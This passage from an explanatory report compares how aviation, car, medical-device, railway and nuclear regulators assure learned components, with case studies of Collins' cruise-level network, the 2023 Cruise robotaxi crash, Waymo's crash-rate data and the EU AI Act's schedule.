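| Engine monitoring with a network that incorporates physics | Evidence about the model's behaviour and about knowledge transferred from earlier training, linked to the system's safety goals |

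The collision-avoidance case has the best prospects for innocuity, because the table contains the right answers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how engineers could use the table to check the network against every entry, as in the rounding method that Cofer lists, and also store each case where the two differ. The paper matches this method to EASA's objectives. EASA acknowledges that statistical generalisation bounds are usually too loose for large networks, but the engineers don't need one here because they have checked every entry and recorded every deviation.

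This turns an open-ended search for unintended behaviour into a finite list. The result covers only the inputs on the table's grid, so the system's correctness also depends on how it treats inputs between the entries and on the table being right. The landing and runway alignment systems can't use the method because they have no such table.

### The Recommended Cruise Level function

Collins Aerospace took a learned component, its Recommended Cruise Level function, to the FAA. The function suggests the best altitude to the pilots, using a compact neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs a lot of computation. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a Collins keynote by Kirov, lists such savings in computation among the reasons for using machine learning on aircraft.

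Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe how the company proceeded. The FAA has a procedure for new technical questions in which it and the applicant work out an answer and record it in an issue paper. Collins began with a white paper that covered:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain;
- the training data, how the company collected and selected them, and the training procedure with its tools and settings;
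- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for an advisory function.

The FAA and Collins agreed on how evidence of this kind could satisfy the airworthiness rules. The FAA approved the resulting issue paper, which applies to several of its technical standard orders, the minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

Bezzecchi and colleagues think this shows that existing processes can certify machine learning. That is fair for functions like this one, although an issue paper settles only how an applicant may show compliance. The applicant must still show it for the finished product. The FAA did not reduce its demands even though the network was only a small part of the software.

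Collins chose the function because it is at level D. The network only makes recommendations to a pilot, who can reject an absurd one. Following a poor one wastes fuel. This let both sides concentrate on the new kinds of evidence without exposing passengers to much risk.

Because the system's criticality was low, Collins also didn't need the detailed tracing and structural coverage that DO-178C requires at higher levels, which a neural network can't provide. Low criticality also makes innocuity easier to show, since the engineers don't have to know every odd altitude the network might suggest if they can show that none could do serious harm.

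The runway alignment system has no such protection, because its output steers the aircraft and, in one version, nobody can refuse a bad command. The cruise-level agreement is therefore a useful precedent for other advisory functions, but it offers little help in showing that a component that acts directly on the aircraft is free of harmful unintended behaviour.

In Europe, several aircraft manufacturers and equipment suppliers have applied to EASA, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA initially excludes levels A and B, so these applications, like the one from Collins, concern functions whose failure would be less severe than hazardous.

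## Cars, medical devices, railways and nuclear plants

Aviation regulators have so far limited learned components to functions whose failure would do little harm. Road regulators have allowed them in riskier functions. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and learned components help determine when they brake.

Daw and Holloway found that the standards for cars, railways and medical devices have much the same basic requirements as the Overarching Properties. The industries differ more in how they classify the causes of harm and how much evidence they require before the public is exposed to a system.

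### Cars: harm with and without a fault

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a camera that freezes and keeps sending the same image. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability, meaning how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The sum of the three ratings determines the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A hazard with a lower total needs only ordinary quality management.

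Suppose a fault makes a car drift slowly out of its lane on a fast road. Severity and exposure are both at their maximum, but almost any driver would correct the drift, so controllability is 1 and the total is 8, which is level B. With nobody at the wheel, controllability becomes 3 and the same fault is level D.

A camera can also miss a pedestrian because the sun is behind her. Nothing has malfunctioned, so this hazard comes under a second standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers inadequate specifications, components that don't perform well enough, and foreseeable misuse. Most misreadings by a neural network fall under this standard.

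ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car follows a clearly marked lane in daylight | The developers know that low sun delays braking for pedestrians |
| **Unknown** | The car meets a strange vehicle that nobody planned for and handles it well | The car meets a combination of events that nobody planned for and handles it badly |

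Developers can address a known hazardous scenario by improving the component, adding another kind of sensor or keeping the car out of those conditions. They first have to find the unknown hazardous scenarios, by driving on public roads, varying simulations and studying other people's crashes.

Nobody can list all the remaining hazards, so developers argue that these are rare. If they accept one dangerous event per 10 million kilometres, for example, the 3/n rule means they would need 30 million kilometres without such an event to support that claim at 95 per cent confidence.

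A second estimate, called Good–Turing, predicts how often new kinds of hazardous scenario will appear. If test cars have driven T kilometres and encountered k kinds exactly once each, testers can expect new kinds at a rate of about k/T per kilometre. With 40 such kinds in 100,000 kilometres, a new one should appear about every 2,500 kilometres, so testing is far from finished. The estimate works only if the test roads resemble the roads in service and the testers notice each hazard. It also doesn't show how dangerous the undiscovered kinds are.

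ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It adds guidance on data, training, verification and monitoring after release, much like aviation's learning assurance.

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, covers products that operate without human supervision. Developers must write a safety case, an argument supported by evidence that the product is safe, and have independent assessors examine it. The standard doesn't set a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. Developers also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show that a claim in the safety case is false. For example, if the case claims that a car keeps track of every pedestrian within ten metres, engineers can disprove the claim before anyone gets hurt by counting how often a nearby pedestrian disappears from the car's records.

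### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. Cruise (2024) published an investigation of the crash that includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Counting from the moment the taxi hit her, the main events were:

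- 2.9 seconds before, a human-driven Nissan in the next lane struck the woman, who had stopped in the crosswalk. The taxi was tracking both of them, but its planning software did not consider that they might collide.
- 0.78 seconds before, she landed in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. The taxi was travelling at 18.4 mph.
- 0.25 seconds before, the taxi began sending commands to brake and steer.
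- At impact, it was still travelling at 18.6 mph. Its lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, could see only her raised leg, and the software wrongly concluded that she was at the side of the car.
- 1.78 seconds after, the taxi came to a stop.
- 1.83 seconds after, it set off again to pull over, and reached 7.7 mph.
- 5.8 seconds after, the software registered that one wheel was turning differently from the others and started to stop the car.
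- 8.8 seconds after, the taxi came to rest with the woman underneath.

The taxi was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision and to move to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place. One of its cameras showed the woman's legs throughout.

Exponent calculated that braking at 0.78 seconds would have avoided the first impact, but concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024) is less forgiving in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pointing out that the taxi had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because a learned component predicted that she would be out of the way in time. They agree about the dragging. Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without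 investigating.

The car's maintenance records showed no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. Koopman takes this as evidence that developers must look for functional insufficiencies, which ISO 21448 covers, as well as defects. A developer who looked only for malfunctions might have caught the map error but not the decision to drive off.

Correctness failed if the software was required to locate an impact correctly, as it presumably was. The mislabelled map is a simpler failure of correctness. The failure of intent seems more serious, because the design allowed the car to move after hitting a person before anybody knew where that person was, and someone struck at the side can also fall under a wheel. Remote staff had a video connection within about five seconds, so a short wait would have let them intervene. Innocuity, as Holloway words it, doesn't apply, because pulling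 over was a required function.

Daw and Holloway match ISO 21448 to innocuity because the standard addresses unintended behaviour in a system that works within its design limits. The Cruise case suggests that the match is only approximate. ISO 21448 also covers inadequate specifications, which are failures of intent.

The manoeuvre that caused the damage was a safety measure, intended to bring the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that this means only that the car has come to a stable stop. NASA advises that a backup must be safe whatever state it starts in, which would have ruled out this manoeuvre.

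### What robotaxi crash records can show

Before this crash, Cruise cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. That record is only weak evidence that they were safer than human drivers. In the cities where Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates, human drivers would injure a pedestrian about once in 2.9 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have an 18 per cent chance of covering five million miles without injuring a pedestrian.

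Waymo has far more data. Its researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers after 7.1 million driverless miles and another after 56.7 million. In the second, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo now applies the same method to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. The table gives some of the results, with the first three rows worked out from the published percentages and differences:

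| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
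| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Chance alone can't explain differences this large. If the human figures are exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is about 79 to 85 per cent for injury crashes and 85 to 99 per cent for serious-injury crashes. The second interval is wider because it is based on three crashes.

The human figures are inexact, though. Robotaxi companies must report any contact that causes damage, while many people never report a crash. A federal estimate is that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers,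 so the results don't show how Waymo compares with a careful, sober driver.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, supports the main finding. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 78 per cent of the incidents were too minor to count. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of the remaining crashes per mile than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds* reports that the data cover 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and that Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

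Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied by city. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* lists reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. The overall percentage is therefore a poor guide to how often the cars will crash in a new city, particularly a snowy one, since none of Waymo's current cities gets much snow.

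*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need to count miles. It can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, but its results agree with the finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes have fallen the most.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Even if none of Waymo's crashes had been fatal, the 3/n bound after 271.3 million miles would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The US average is roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the bound would be only slightly lower. Showing a fatal crash rate 80 per cent below that average would take about 1.25 billion miles without a fatal crash. The average also includes rural roads and motorways, so it may be the wrong comparison for city streets.

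The miles also come from many versions of the software. Adding them together is a reasonable way to judge the effect of Waymo's service on road safety, but a recent update could have introduced a fault that the record doesn't yet reflect. Before releasing a version, Waymo uses a safety case, not the crash record, to decide whether it is safe enough. It uses the record afterwards to check whether that way of deciding works.

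### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

Certification of a medical device starts from its intended use, which states the device's purpose, its patients and its users. For example, software may be intended to mark possible tumours on chest X-rays of adults for a radiologist to review. Using it on children, or without a radiologist, falls outside that intended use, much as fog might fall outside the operational design domain of a camera network.

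Manufacturers then follow ISO 14971, the risk management standard. They identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, reduce the risk and judge whether what remains is acceptable. They should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings. Regulators can also weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefit. Software that misses one tumour in ten may be worth having if radiologists who use it miss fewer than they would alone. Aviation has no similar allowance, since an attitude display's usefulness on other flights doesn't offset a misleading reading.

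Daw and Holloway find the counterpart to innocuity in this risk management and in surveillance after sale. Manufacturers have to handle complaints, report serious incidents and watch for hazards they missed. This surveillance matters for learned components because a frozen model can become less accurate as a hospital's scanners and patients change. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use.

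The FDA has also found a way to handle retraining. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The agency issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the X-ray model on images from new scanners;
- a protocol for making and testing each change, with the data, the measures and the pass marks;
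- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as each one passes its tests. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

This approach could suit aviation, where every retrained network currently has to go through assurance again. But the regulator would rely on the protocol to catch bad updates that nobody at the agency would examine. If each bad update has a 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten will pass. Reusing the same test images makes this worse.

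### Railways and nuclear plants: leaving things out

A stopped train is usually safe, so engineers can design railway signalling to turn signals red on almost any detected fault. The European standards EN 50128, for software, and EN 50129, for the safety case, use four safety integrity levels. At the highest level, a function may fail dangerously no more than about once in 100 million hours. Daw and Holloway note that the top two levels require independent verification and often formal methods. In a well-known case, the developers of the Paris Métro's driverless line 14, which opened in 1998, mathematically proved that the safety-critical software met its specification.

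EN 50128 lists artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults during operation and marks it "not recommended" at all four safety integrity levels. That entry is about software that repairs itself, so it does not strictly forbid a learned component that detects obstacles on the track. Such a component would still have difficulty meeting specification and traceability requirements that were written for conventional code. It is easier to justify as an addition to conventional signalling, which keeps trains apart whether or not the network detects anything.

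Nuclear regulators are the strictest about functions that a system doesn't need. In its guidance on communication between digital systems, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises designers to keep safety systems as simple as possible and to put functions that aren't necessary for safety elsewhere, even if they would make the safety system more reliable. Under that rule, engineers would have had to move Ariane 5's alignment function out of the flight software or justify its presence. Removing a function is better evidence of innocuity than arguing that it is harmless, but engineers don't have that option with a neural network.

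The nuclear industry also limits the reliability it claims for software. The international standard IEC 61226 suggests claiming no better than about one failure in 10,000 demands for any single system that depends on software, however well its developers worked. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act, for example by shutting down the reactor. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 simulated demands without a failure would support that claim. Running that many tests is practical, but aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour is too strict to test this way. Where a plant needs more reliability, designers add a second system that works differently, often without software.

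Learned components are poorly suited to a reactor's protection system and more plausible in maintenance and inspection. In a joint paper in September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States advised developers to consider how serious an AI failure would be and how much the AI can do without a human. This advice is similar to the FAA's plan to start where mistakes would do little harm.

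### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act adds general duties for "high-risk" AI to these industries' own rules. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists them as risk management, quality management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and conformity assessment. The risk management must cover known and reasonably foreseeable risks, so a provider doesn't have to show that a model is free of harmful behaviour that nobody could have foreseen.

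These duties were to start in August 2026 for some systems and in August 2027 for others. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. How they reach a product depends on its type:

| Product | How the high-risk duties apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety components in electricity supply, which could include a nuclear plant's | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | Directly, unless medical device law already has similar requirements | 2 August 2028 |
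| Cars, trains and aircraft | Mainly through each industry's own legislation | Depends on that legislation |
| Machinery | Through machinery law | 2 August 2028 |

The last two rows are easy to get wrong. The August 2028 date is for products in section A of the Act's first annex, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but FEDIL's summary puts cars and aviation under it. Cars, trains and aircraft are in section B, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that only certain provisions of the Act apply to section B directly. This is why EASA is writing its own rules for aviation. The amendment moved machinery to section B as well.

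For medical devices, the Commission can limit the Act's duties where they overlap with medical device law, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The amendment also narrows the term "safety component". AI that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically count as one if its failure would endanger nobody, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). An advisory function like the cruise-level network might therefore be exempt from the duties.

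### Evidence before release or after it

All of these industries collect evidence after release. They differ in how much they let it stand in for evidence beforehand:

| Industry | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The regulator approves the design | Service experience can expose a wrong assumption or support later approvals |
| Cars in the United States | Manufacturers certify themselves against federal standards; some states also require permits for driverless cars | Regulators investigate crashes and can order recalls |
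| Medical devices | For most riskier devices, the regulator or an approved body reviews the evidence | Manufacturers must report serious incidents and can make changes that the regulator agreed in advance |
| Railways | Independent assessors examine the safety case and an authority approves the system | A long record can support reusing the same equipment |
| Nuclear plants | The regulator examines the safety case before operation | Operating experience adds to that case but can't replace it |

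American car regulation relies most on evidence from service, and nuclear regulation least. The harm a single accident can do explains much of the difference. A fleet of taxis produces millions of miles of data a week or a month, and one crash usually harms a few people. A common goal for new reactors is less than one accident with core damage in 100,000 years of operation. By the 3/n rule, the world's 440 or so reactors would have to run for almost 700 years without such an accident to demonstrate that rate.

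Evidence from service can establish what no test before release could, such as Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes on real streets. But people had to share those streets with the cars while Waymo collected the data, so the case for allowing the cars there had to be made without it.

Evidence from service also depends on honest reporting. By the morning after the San Francisco crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the taxi had dragged the woman. Koopman recounts that the company's first two written reports to the federal regulator, on 3 and 11 October, left this out. Investigators hired by Cruise found no proof that its staff meant to mislead regulators. The staff had tried to play a full video at several meetings, without pointing out the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit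 on 24 October. For the three weeks before that, cars with the same software could have made the same manoeuvre. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.
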